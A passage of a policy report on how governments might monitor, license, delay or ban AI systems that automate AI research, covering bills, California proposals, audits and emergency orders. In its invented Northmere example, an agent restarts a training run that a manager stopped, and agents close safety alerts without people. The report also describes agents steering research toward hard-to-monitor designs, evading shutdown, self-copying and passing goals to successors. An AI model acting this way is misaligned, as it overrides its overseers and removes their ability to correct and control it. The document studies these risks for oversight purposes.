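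Whitesides announced the bill on 29 August in his office's press release, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. He argued that Washington was "essentially flying blind" on how fast companies were automating research, and presented the bill as a response to Pacing the Frontier, a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies. They had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, which is much more than the bill would do.

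It builds on an existing arrangement in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, tests some models before their release under voluntary memorandums of understanding with developers. NIST's AI centre was still called CAISI when Whitesides announced the bill. By mid-November, Pistillo and colleagues were using its new name, CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

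The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), in a draft dated 20 August, would forbid NIST's director to sign a memorandum for such a test unless the developer agreed to disclose, on request, how far AI systems had helped to build the model under test. The draft gives three examples of what the director could ask for:

- any metric of this that the developer already keeps in the ordinary course of business
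- an estimate of how much AI did without human review
- a description of how the developer arrived at that estimate.

The test would also have to cover the model's ability to do AI research autonomously. Separately, NIST would have to use the disclosures and other information to assess trends in this and other AI capabilities.

These conditions bind the government, not the companies. A developer that does not want to disclose anything can decline to sign, although PRIA's summary describes the conditions as new rules for developers. Harrigan stresses in *Congressman Pat Harrigan Co-Leads Bipartisan Bill to Track Self-Improving AI* (Office of Rep. Pat Harrigan, 2026) that the bill creates no new mandates and keeps participation voluntary. Voluntary participation probably makes the bill easier to pass. But if a developer refused to disclose its figures, NIST would also lose the test results,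 because the director could no longer agree to a test without the figures.

The disclosures would also lag behind the research. Suppose a company uses model A to build model B, and brings B to NIST for testing in June. The director could ask how much of the work A had done. But if the company had been using B to build model C since March, the director could not ask about that under this clause until the company brought C in for testing. A company that kept C for its own use might never do so. The timing depends on what counts as "pre-deployment", which the draft does not define. If internal use counts as deployment, the test should come before the company starts using B to build C.

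Whitesides's announcement mentions the July break-in, which no federal agency anticipated. The bill would not have changed that, because it covers AI's role in building models, not how companies contain agents during their own tests.

The estimate of unreviewed work is the most useful item in the draft, because no developer publishes one and it bears directly on oversight. But a company could easily lower its estimate by having someone glance at every change and reporting that humans had reviewed all of it. Figures from different companies would also be hard to compare, since each would hand over whatever it already tracks. Anthropic rates its work by automation level, for example, while OpenAI uses the same taxonomy of tasks to report how often its agents succeed. The draft sets no common format, deadline or penalty. Its main effect would be to make tests of autonomous research a fixed part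 of federal evaluations. Currently, NIST and each developer decide together whether to include them.

### California's proposal for mandatory reporting

California's Government Operations Agency proposed a much stronger system in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, its response to Governor Newsom's September executive order. The report is dated 16 November, and Newsom released it on 18 November. The agency consulted the state's emergency office and four outside experts, Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

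The agency recommends two kinds of disclosure about automated research. According to Pistillo and colleagues, developers would have to report automation levels, much as Anthropic already does voluntarily. According to CalMatters, they would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Automation levels describe how people and agents share the work, but someone has to judge how automated each task is. Measuring computing power requires less judgement, and an inspector could compare the figure with a data centre's records, but it does not show what the agents did or whether anyone supervised them.

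The state would have an independent check on both figures. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed independent verification organisations would assess developers throughout development and give state regulators unredacted findings. A company could still withhold evidence from the public, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence, but not from the state.

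The agency also suggests that the state consider assigning evaluators to companies instead of letting them choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories because they want to be invited back. To keep a licence, an organisation would have to remain independent and technically competent.

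Two further recommendations would give governments information that scheduled reports miss. One would shorten the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours. The other would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. This would not by itself protect the engineers who work with research agents every day, because SB 53 covers only staff whose job is to manage the risk of such incidents.

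California's agency wants the state to have the power to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) and to order emergency shutdowns. Officials would need to know how automated a company's research was to limit RSI sensibly, and companies' reports would provide that information. The governor's office describes the power over RSI as authority to cap it, but Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026), says the report includes a ban.

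None of this is law. The legislature returned on 7 December, the first day members could propose new bills, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after he takes office in January. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers instead of waiting. The praise that Newsroom America collects is weak evidence of the plan's chances, because the governor's office supplied it and most of it comes from groups that already wanted stricter rules.

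### What researchers and OpenAI would add

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider standardised reports to officials and outside auditors. They want the reports to help governments judge how likely an intelligence explosion is, whether one has started, and whether people still control the research.

Judging how likely an explosion is requires data that nobody outside the companies has. Chan and colleagues want to know how each company divides its research spending among staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running agents. Suppose a company doubles its agents' effort and progress barely changes. If computing power for experiments also doubled, good ideas have probably become harder to find, and an explosion is less likely. If it didn't increase, the agents may just lack chips for experiments, and progress could jump when more arrive. Total spending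 alone would not distinguish the two cases.

For oversight, they would have companies describe how they decide to give research agents a wider role, where agents influence high-stakes decisions, and what incidents have occurred. They also want governments to fund outside organisations that can do the measuring, because otherwise few people could assess the data officials receive.

Pistillo and colleagues ask for a narrower set of information. Apollo Research had predicted in a 2025 primer, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, that companies would use their most capable systems internally first and that these systems would pose the greatest risk of loss of control. The November report proposes a reporting standard to address this concern, which a CAISSI task force would write quickly and then revise. The standard would measure how far agents have taken over reviewing research and making decisions about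 it, because Pistillo and colleagues expect those parts of the handover to be still under way in 2027 and 2028. It would not measure the pace of progress. Apollo's reports would therefore be worse than Chan and colleagues' for detecting an explosion, but better for detecting a loss of control in a company whose progress had not sped up.

Apollo's standard includes some details that other proposals lack. Companies would separately report safety alerts that agents close without human review, along with how long they took to fix. Otherwise, a company could improve its average response time by removing its human reviewers. CAISSI could also draw up a common list of consequential decisions, such as whether to keep building on a particular version of a model, and companies would have to state who makes each one. As a precedent for planting flaws, Apollo cites American clinical laboratories, which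 must test samples whose contents the regulator knows and the laboratory does not, or face sanctions.

CAISSI could probably write the standard without a new statute, but companies could ignore it. Pistillo and colleagues doubt that voluntary reporting will be enough in the long run, and propose that lawmakers clarify that existing duties to assess risks and publish safety information cover the handover of research. The standard would also fit the Whitesides bill, which lets the director decide what to ask for. If the director asked every developer for the items in the standard, the answers would at least be comparable.

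OpenAI proposed a federal system in June 2026, a day after the White House issued an executive order on AI innovation and security. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a stronger CAISI would evaluate frontier models and measure recursive self-improvement. A federal law would adopt the main provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws and override state rules. OpenAI's plan would spare developers from filing several different reports. It could also block California's new proposal, which came five months later and goes well beyond those three state laws. CAISI would need companies' own records, as well as its tests of their models, to measure self-improvement.

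Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, also urged the Trump administration in June to evaluate autonomous AI systems. According to LeoDex's *Senator Banks urges Trump administration to evaluate autonomous AI systems*, his letter supported voluntary federal testing but proposed no specific regulations or numerical thresholds. The letter is evidence that the subject concerns some Republicans as well as Democrats.

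### A specimen quarterly report

The following report is from an invented developer, Northmere, which has 1,000 researchers, and combines items from several proposals. A chip-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. Northmere's 240 million chip-hours in the second quarter shown equals about 110,000 chips running continuously.

| Item | Oct–Dec 2026 | Jan–Mar 2027 | Who asks for something like it |
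|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks at AL4 | 30% | 44% | California, Chan and colleagues, Pistillo and colleagues |
| Tasks at AL5 | 0% | 0% | The same |
| Lines of research with every task at AL4 or above | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 | Pistillo and colleagues |
| Spending on research staff | $250 million | $250 million | Chan and colleagues |
| Chip-hours for large training runs | 120 million | 132 million | Chan and colleagues |
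| Chip-hours for experiments | 56 million | 60 million | Chan and colleagues |
| Part of these that agents used at their own discretion | 2 million | 9 million | Pistillo and colleagues |
| Chip-hours for running research agents | 24 million | 48 million | California, Chan and colleagues |
| Pace of progress, where 2025 = 1 (95% interval) | 1.5 (1.1 to 2.1) | 1.6 (1.1 to 2.3) | Chan and colleagues |
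| Planted flaws that got past every check | 12 of 200 | 22 of 200 | Pistillo and colleagues |
| Median time to remedy a serious alert, when people handled it | 3 hours | 7 hours | Pistillo and colleagues |
| Serious alerts that agents closed without a person | 40% | 65% | Pistillo and colleagues |
| Reserved decisions that an agent made | 0 | 1 | Pistillo and colleagues |

Northmere adds that the three flagged lines of research are chip code, training data filtering, and training methods for its next model. It says the reserved decision was in February, when an agent restarted a training run that a manager had stopped.

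A regulator could tell that agents have taken on more of the work across the company, not just in a few unusual projects. If every line of research has the same number of tasks, the three flagged lines account for 7.5% of all tasks. Without those lines, 39% of the remaining tasks are at AL4 (36.5 of 92.5 percentage points), compared with 30% the quarter before.

The size of the automated workforce is harder to determine. Agents used twice as many chip-hours, but they did four times as much work if Northmere's newer model needs half as much computing power for the same job, and no more than before if it needs twice as much. The regulator would have to ask which models the agents ran on and how much computing power those models need.

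The experiments that agents chose for themselves deserve a closer look. At the speed used earlier for an AI chip, 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 9 million chip-hours come to

9 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 = 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than the 10^25 FLOP at which the Sanders-Casar pause would apply to a model, but the agents may have run thousands of small experiments rather than trained one model of that size. Readers could tell which if the report also gave the size of the largest run that agents started without approval.

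The report does not show whether research has sped up since the previous quarter, because the estimates of pace are 1.5 and 1.6 and their intervals overlap almost completely. Agents' work in February may also not affect test scores until the next model finishes training in the summer. The small change in pace, despite a doubling in agents' computing power, therefore does not show that returns to research are low. Two quarters of reports from one company are too little data to estimate those returns, though several years of reports from all the large developers might be enough.

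The evidence on oversight is more worrying, though no single figure is conclusive. The share of planted flaws that went undetected rose from 6% to 11%. If the true rate had not changed, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time, and Northmere may also have planted subtler flaws in the second quarter. But people also took more than twice as long to deal with serious alerts, and agents closed more alerts on their own. Together, these changes suggest that reviewers are falling behind.

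Northmere's 0% at AL5 offers little reassurance. The company rated its own tasks, and the rating reflects how it intended to organise the work, which was not always how the work was done. In February, for example, an agent restarted a training run on its own authority.

A sensible regulator would spend April asking about the line on training methods, because a mistake there could carry over into the next model. It would ask who approves changes, whether those people understand them, and why the agent was able to restart the run. Under the Whitesides bill, NIST could ask Northmere for figures only as part of a test Northmere had agreed to, and only about how it had built the tested model. California would receive the automation levels and the agents' computing power on its own authority, but might not learn about the planted flaws or the training run.

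### Objections to mandatory reports

Developers can object that the reports would expose trade secrets. Northmere's rivals would like to know that it had automated its work on training methods, and how it divides its chips among training, experiments and agents reveals something about its strategy. But most of the figures are quantities rather than methods, and rivals would not see a confidential report. The US Freedom of Information Act already exempts trade secrets from disclosure. The objection still has some merit, because the most useful evidence is often the most sensitive, as METR's experience at Anthropic showed. If a law let companies leave out whatever they considered a trade secret, the reports would contain mainly the least important figures.

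Confidential reports can also leak. An archive showing how close each American company was to full automation would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services, and it would be more exposed if California, New York and the federal government all held copies. Having a single federal recipient would reduce that risk, which favours OpenAI's approach. Governments could also collect only summary figures and have inspectors read the supporting documents at the company. Some risk would remain, but a short report would add little to the existing danger of theft, because the models and code on the company's own computers are worth far more to a thief than summary figures.

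Misleading indicators can be worse than none. A legislator who reads that no task is at AL5 may conclude that nothing needs attention. Companies would also learn which figures officials question and arrange their work to improve them. Measures that are harder to manipulate, such as planted flaws chosen by an outsider, would help, as would a regulator with the authority to change the list of indicators. But Dean Ball, who opposes federal safety standards for now, concedes in Hyperdimensional that the country currently relies mostly on faith in the frontier laboratories for automation to go well. Imperfect figures would be better than that if officials treated them as a reason to ask questions rather than as final answers.

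A more serious complaint is that a government may receive the reports and be unable to act on them. In the scenario calculated earlier from Chan and colleagues' averages, progress accelerates from two to ten times its original speed in about seven and a half months. A legislature that began writing a law only after the doubling would probably finish too late. For this reason, Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare their responses in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. Pistillo and colleagues add that emergency plans are likely to fail if officials do not know that agents run the research they are trying to contain. Even without new powers, a government could use the reports to plan, warn other agencies or call a company's executives to a hearing. But the complaint is largely right about the Whitesides bill, which provides for no action beyond NIST's assessment of trends.

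Reports might also encourage a race. If a company learned that a competitor had automated half its research, it might remove its human reviewers to keep up. The fear of falling behind is strong because, as Anthropic expects, an early advantage could grow into a lasting lead once models help to build their successors. A government that learned of a rival country's progress might also push its own companies to go faster. Confidentiality limits the effect between companies, which in any case already publicise how much of their work AI does. Between countries, secrecy could make the race worse, because each side may assume that the other is further ahead than it is. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments agree on norms for reporting early warning signs to each other, along with other measures to build confidence. No such exchange of research indicators exists yet, so whether it would slow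 a race or speed it up is a matter of judgement.

Officials could also misuse what they learn. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed powers over automated research could let a government slow down every company except one it favours. Reports would show officials where each company was most vulnerable to delay, though reports alone do not create those powers. A law can reduce this risk by applying the same indicators to every large developer and requiring officials to give written reasons for singling one out.

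## Proposals for licences, human approval and emergency orders

A developer that only has to report its work can continue whatever it has reported. Stronger proposals would allow automated research only under certain conditions. Some apply before a developer trains a model, others while agents do the research, and others only after an agent has caused or threatened serious harm.

### Permission before training

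ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* sets out a licensing scheme for the United States. ControlAI, an advocacy group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, wrote it when the federal AI centre was still called the AI Safety Institute. The scheme would turn that institute into an independent regulator with three kinds of licence:

| Licence | Who needs it | What the applicant must provide |
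|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers that plan to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP | A detailed plan for reducing risks, including how to shut the system down |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second | Tracking of hardware and checks on who the customers are |
| Application | Developers that build something on a licensed model | The purposes and sectors the model will serve |

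The compute licence would cover very small facilities. At the AI chip speed used earlier, 250 chips reach 10^17 operations a second and would need more than three years to reach the training threshold. Northmere, the invented developer in the specimen report, has 110,000 chips and would need less than three days. A regulator would therefore receive applications from hundreds of ordinary data centres and for many training runs at every large developer.

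The application licence matters most for automated research, because a company could turn an existing model into a team of research agents without starting a large training run. The company would have to declare AI research as a purpose. But approval would be automatic if an application closely resembled an earlier one and brought no significant gain in capability. A developer could therefore expand its agents' role in many small steps, as it could under the EU's Code.

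The regulator's commissioners would decide policy. The president would nominate them, the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold much more than half the seats. A separate board of experts would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown. A developer without a licence could not go ahead. ControlAI's version of the proposal for other countries would also let a regulator revoke licences, delete systems and pursue criminal charges against developers that break its prohibitions. Neither version gives the regulator a deadline or the applicant a right of appeal. One prohibition covers AI systems that improve other AI systems, so the regulator would have to refuse an application for fully automated research however good the safeguards were.

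Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a weaker measure in September 2025, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data, details of how the model was trained, and its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). A developer that did not comply could not deploy its system and would be fined at least $1 million a day. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a year of minimum fines would be about 1.8% of revenue.

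S. 2938 resembles a licensing scheme, but the Department of Energy could not refuse a developer permission to release a model. Developers would have to take part in the tests but would not have to pass them. If the testers found that a model deceived its operators, they would report this to the company and could recommend ways to contain the model, after which the company could release it.

The ban on deployment also doesn't cover internal research, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. But the duty to take part starts when a developer takes steps to begin a training run, so the department could learn about an unreleased research model unless the developer successfully argued that a model kept for its own use was not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce".

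The bill might contribute most to rules on automated research through the permanent oversight system, including licensing requirements, that the department would have to recommend to Congress within 360 days. The department's analysis would have to cover models' ability to automate AI development. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a bill-tracking page, showed no action by June 2026 beyond the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee. Like the Whitesides bill, the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

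In September 2026, OpenAI also proposed that safety cases be required before frontier training runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, also called that September for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026).

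A safety case is harder to make before training than before deployment, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The developer would have to argue from predictions of the model's capabilities and from the precautions around the training run. The developer would also need a plan for a model that turns out more capable than predicted, with a named person who can stop the run. If agents will carry out the training, the safety case must also cover those agents, which the developer can test. A safety case restrains a developer only if someone outside the company can reject it.

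### Decisions that people must keep

A licence can specify which decisions agents may not make. Pistillo and colleagues divide the important decisions into two groups. Direction-setting means choosing research questions and the experiments to answer them. Authorization means approving steps that would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects if they were wrong, such as starting an expensive training run.

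Authorization is easier to protect by law because each approval is a single event with a date and a signature, and an inspector can check whether a person with the right authority gave it. Companies already leave such decisions to chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees, so a statute could begin by requiring this practice.

Setting a research direction has no comparable moment of approval. In one Anthropic project that Pistillo and colleagues describe, agents designed every experiment, and people's only meaningful contribution was to set the direction. Suppose an agent ranks 50 possible experiments and a researcher approves the top five. She has formally chosen them, but the agent determined which 50 she saw and in what order. A law that required people to make every choice of experiment would either stop a lot of useful work or produce thousands of formal approvals like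 this one.

Pistillo and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent left to direct research could steer a company toward designs that are hard to monitor, or approve safety experiments that waste resources. They also think misalignment may be harder to notice in these high-level choices than in a narrow task. A workable compromise would let agents choose experiments within a research plan and a computing budget that a person has approved, and require a new approval for anything outside them.

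### Making developers wait

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* requiring developers to wait at least nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. A model that finished on 1 March could serve customers at once but could not help to build its successor until 1 December. The group calls its proposals tentative and says it has evaluated this one less thoroughly than some others.

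The faster progress is, the more effect the delay would have. At today's pace, a nine-month-old model is nine months of progress behind the newest. At ten times that pace, it would be behind by as much progress as now takes seven and a half years, although the delay would help keep the pace from getting that high. People who doubt that an intelligence explosion is possible should therefore expect the rule to be a small burden, which may make it easier for them to accept.

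The public would also get each new model before the developer's own research teams could use it, giving outsiders time to find faults before the model influenced the next one. The AI Futures Project had already proposed an agreement between the United States and China in *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the two countries would pause new training runs and later resume them under a joint regime that requires companies to publish their algorithms. The commentary *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* praises the plan's aim of narrowing the gap between the models that company staff can use and those available to everyone else. The nine-month delay would go further and reverse that gap for AI research.

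The rule has some loopholes. Developers keep training models after the main run, so a nine-month-old model with last week's improvements may be much better than the original. Few models would qualify if every update reset a model's age, but a company could put most of its progress into updates if none did. Auditors would also have to decide which uses count as AI research, since an engineer might ask the newest model a general programming question and use the answer in a training run. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

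As an alternative, it suggests that developers use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. They would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions. Auditors would not have to judge whether each experiment was about safety, because a company that used the safety share to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its competitors. In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay allows faster progress than these minimums at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher levels, where the Project thinks extra time is most useful.

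The AI Futures Project would eventually prefer a limit on risk itself. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely each company was to cause an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would set a maximum. As an example, the project imagines that moving at full speed from fully automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk. It supposes that regulation could cut this to about 40%, and arrives at a limit of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. The numbers fit together if the period stays at 18 months, because 54 company-months at 1% each add up to a 42% risk:

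1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 0.42

If a slower pace stretched the same period to three years, the limit would have to be about half as high. The assessors would also need to distinguish a 1% risk from a 2% risk for an event that has never happened, and no known method can do that. The project acknowledges that companies would put pressure on the assessors and that a hostile government could use their judgements to punish a company it disliked. A delay or a fixed share of computing power is cruder, but it applies equally to every company and is easier to check.

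### Audits of what staff understand

The comprehension audits described earlier would make permission to continue depend on whether the people responsible for the work understand it. Bodkin and colleagues apply the audits to a "contribution", a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new training method or the conclusion of an experiment. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results is responsible for all of it, even if hundreds of agents carried it out.

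The auditors study the work before telling the team about the audit, then hold a meeting of up to about 90 minutes at short notice so that people can't learn the answers in advance. The team must have someone who can explain each important part of the work, but no single person has to know everything. Bodkin and colleagues set a stricter standard for the design, the code and the research process than for the results. In one of their invented examples, a team that took a shortcut to meet a deadline still passes because its members understand exactly what they left out. A pass therefore shows that people understand the work, but not that the work is safe.

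There are three grades. A pass has no consequences. A conditional pass gives the team a deadline to fill less serious gaps. A failure brings the halt described earlier. The halt covers systems for internal use as well as public releases, and lasts until the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the same restrictions apply until it does. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force in the meantime so that teams have no incentive to appeal just to gain time.

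The audits have not yet been tried at a frontier developer. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits over three months, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time (about 45 hours per audit) and 150 hours of the company's. Two auditors would grade each team separately, and the pilot would count as successful only if they agreed at least 90% of the time. A low failure rate would be hard to interpret, since the staff might understand their work well or the auditors might be asking the wrong questions.

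### Orders after something goes wrong

None of these conditions would stop an agent already causing harm. Two House bills, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), contain emergency powers, and California's Government Operations Agency has recommended giving the state the power to order shutdowns. The value of such a power for automated research depends on what triggers it, how much it can stop and who reviews the order.

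The trigger for an emergency order is difficult to word. S. 2938 defines a "loss-of-control scenario" to include any case in which an AI system acts against its instructions or beyond its intended scope. The bill uses this definition only to decide what to test for. As an emergency trigger, it would be too broad, because it would cover an agent that edited the wrong file as well as the one that restarted Northmere's training run. A trigger that required deaths or large financial losses would be too narrow, because sabotaged research may do no visible harm until the next model is in use. A better trigger might combine a serious breach, such as an agent evading a shutdown or copying itself outside the company, with evidence that the developer can't or won't contain it.

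Agreeing on how to define such terms can take years. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, and that four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

An order should also be no broader than the danger requires. The AI Futures Project argues that if a company catches a model trying to pass its goals on to its successor, the most important step is to take that model out of use until there are good safeguards. An order to stop all research would achieve this, but it would also stop the people investigating the problem. Officials could first suspend the agents involved, preserve their records and freeze any model they had helped to train. They could shut down a whole data centre if those steps failed.

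Quick review matters because a mistaken order is expensive. If an hour on one of Northmere's chips costs $2, a complete shutdown would waste more than $5 million of computing time a day. An order might take effect at once but expire after a few days unless a court or an independent panel extended it. The panel would need evidence, which the company could contest, and this is another reason to preserve the agents' records first.

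Even a well-designed order would be slow compared with the agents. OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop a run after its staff began reviewing it, and a government would first have to learn of the problem. The developer's own staff must therefore be able to stop agents without waiting for an official. A government order is useful mainly when staff can no longer stop the agents or their managers refuse to do so.

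### One request from application to audit

Suppose a future law combined a licence, a nine-month delay and comprehension audits. Northmere wants agents running on its new model to choose and run their own experiments on training methods. It submits a safety case, the results of tests in which agents were told to sabotage research, and a list of decisions that people will still make. All the times below are illustrative.

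| Date | What happens | What agents may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The new model finishes training and Northmere applies for a licence | Research with models that finished training by 1 June 2026 |
| 30 April 2027 | The regulator returns the application and asks for a limit on the size of experiments | The same |
| 28 May 2027 | The regulator grants the licence | Research with models that finished training by 28 August 2026 |
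| 1 December 2027 | The delay ends | Choose and run experiments with the new model |
| 14 January 2028 | Auditors question the team about a change to the training method | The same |
| 21 January 2028 | The team fails the audit | Continue with work that doesn't depend on the change |
| 11 February 2028 | Auditors confirm that the team now understands the change | Choose and run experiments as before |

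The licence lets agents choose experiments within an approved research plan, but a person must authorize any experiment that needs more than 100,000 chip-hours and any change to how the company monitors agents. In December, the agents find that the model learns faster without one of the filters on its training data. Their supervisor approves the change because test scores have improved. At the audit, nobody can say what the filter removed. After three weeks, the team finds that it had removed examples of how to deceive a monitor, and restores the filter.

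The delay accounts for all nine months before Northmere's agents can start. The licence takes almost three months but doesn't lengthen the wait, because the delay runs at the same time. The failed audit holds up one change for three weeks. At Northmere's pace of 1.6 times the 2025 rate, the model would be out of date by the equivalent of more than 14 months of progress at the 2025 rate by the time it could do research. If the delay started only when the regulator granted the licence, the agents would have to wait until the end of February 2028.

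Existing proposals would give quite different results if applied alone. ControlAI's regulator would have to reject the application. Under S. 2938, Northmere could start its agents on 1 March if it took part in the testing programme, and nobody would ask about the filter unless the testers happened to notice its effects.

### Expertise, formality and rivals

Critics of licensing doubt that officials could judge an application like Northmere's. Dean Ball's argument, described earlier, applies more strongly to licences than to reports, because an official who grants a licence has to know whether the safeguards are good enough. A lack of staff can also make a rule ineffective. In the federal system that OpenAI proposed in June, developers would have to submit models for evaluation before release, but they could release them if the evaluators missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology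 concludes that such a requirement binds developers only as far as the agency's capacity allows.

One reply is to fund more capacity. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommended at least $84 million a year for the federal AI centre, and ControlAI suggests charging developers fees, as the US Food and Drug Administration does. The number of experts needed may be modest. If auditors examined one contribution a quarter in each of Northmere's 40 lines of research, and spent 45 hours on each contribution, the work would take the equivalent of three or four full-time people. But these people would have to be as skilled as the researchers they question, and frontier developers want to hire them too. Bodkin and colleagues admit that few organisations can do this work yet and that most depend on developers for access. A regulator could probably enforce a delay and audits with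 the expertise available soon. Judging the safety case for a training run carried out by agents is much harder, and nobody has shown that it can be done well.

Another objection is that approval will become a formality. People tend to accept what their agents suggest, and an OpenAI researcher who writes under the name roon has said that staff have little choice but to ask another copy of a model to read what the first one produced. An official with hundreds of applications might do the same. Comprehension audits partly address this, because people who expect questions have a reason to read the work. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. That result comes from a different setting and may not hold when agents produce more than anyone can read. If it does not, the company would have to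 slow its agents down or fail its audits, a choice that a signature requirement would not force.

Delay might also help rivals. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. It argues that the United States could slow down for a while without losing its lead, partly because Chinese developers learn from American models and algorithms and so would slow down too. American companies are also poorly protected against theft by foreign states, so faster progress might give China better models to steal. If China came close to overtaking the United States, the government could lift the restrictions.

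But the lead is shorter than the delay. If Chinese developers used their newest models for research while American ones used models nine months old, the Chinese research agents would be one to five months more advanced. American companies would still have more chips and better models to sell, but they would lose their advantage in automated research, which the argument about acceleration depends on. On the project's own figures, a delay of three or four months would avoid this, though it would give less protection. The Institute for Progress would not impose burdens until there is clear evidence of danger. It proposes that the government specify in advance which automated research is too risky, and only then give companies incentives to move resources to safety research or to wider use of existing models.

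A uniform delay is fairly neutral between American companies because each waits equally long. Licences are less neutral because a large company can employ a department to write safety cases, while a small one may lose months over its first application. The regulator could reduce the difference by publishing successful applications with the confidential parts removed, but a company that had already been through the process would still have an advantage.

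## Proposals to ban or pause self-improving AI

A licence lets a company that meets certain conditions hand research to its AI agents. Some legislators and advocacy groups think no conditions would be enough, at least for now, and want the law to forbid the practice. Their proposals forbid different things, though news reports tend to describe them all as bans on superintelligence.

A law could ban the activity of AI systems building better AI systems. It could instead ban the product that people fear the activity will lead to, an artificial superintelligence. Or it could pause the development of all large models until a government has written rules for them. Three more projects at Northmere, the invented developer, show how much the choice matters:

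| Project | Ban on self-improvement | Ban on superintelligence | Pause above 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers train a translation model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, without agents | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Agents run a closed loop on models of 10^24 FLOP each | Forbidden | Allowed until the loop produces a superintelligence | Allowed |
| Agents fine-tune an existing large model so that it deceives people less | Depends on whether this counts as improvement | Allowed | Forbidden |

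Only the ban on self-improvement would stop the closed loop at the start. A ban on superintelligence would apply once the dangerous system existed, or once someone could show that the company was trying to build it. The pause would stop even a translation model that raises no concern and has no effect on the loop. A legislature concerned about automated research would therefore want to ban self-improvement, but that ban is also the hardest to word because people and agents share the work in many ways.

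### From red lines to a draft treaty

In March 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing proposed a ban on self-improving AI. Their statement, signed by Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, among others, listed self-improvement as one of five "red lines", along with seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks and deceiving developers.

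The Beijing wording is better in some ways than what legislators have written since. It covers an AI system that creates a new system of similar or greater ability, so it applies to a model that trains a separate successor. It requires human assistance as well as approval, and a manager who only signs off on each training run has hardly assisted. But the statement has no legal force and does not specify how much assistance is enough.

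In March 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, asked the Trump administration for a moratorium on AI systems that could escape human control, including systems able to improve or copy themselves. In October it released a statement calling instead for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that this could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed the statement, including Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio.

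The October statement was simpler and drew far more attention, but it no longer mentioned self-improvement. A company could comply with it and still run a closed loop, as long as it stopped before the loop produced a superintelligence. If progress were fast by then, the company might not notice in time to stop.

ControlAI's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims to hold off superintelligence for 20 years. It would ban both superintelligence itself and AI systems that improve other AI systems. The second ban is meant as a safety margin for the first, because such systems could bring about superintelligence too quickly for anyone to intervene.

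The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on the risks of superintelligence since the 2000s, went much further in a draft international agreement of November 2025. Countries that joined would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The draft would also restrict research into better training methods, no matter who does it, so that better software does not make the limit less effective.

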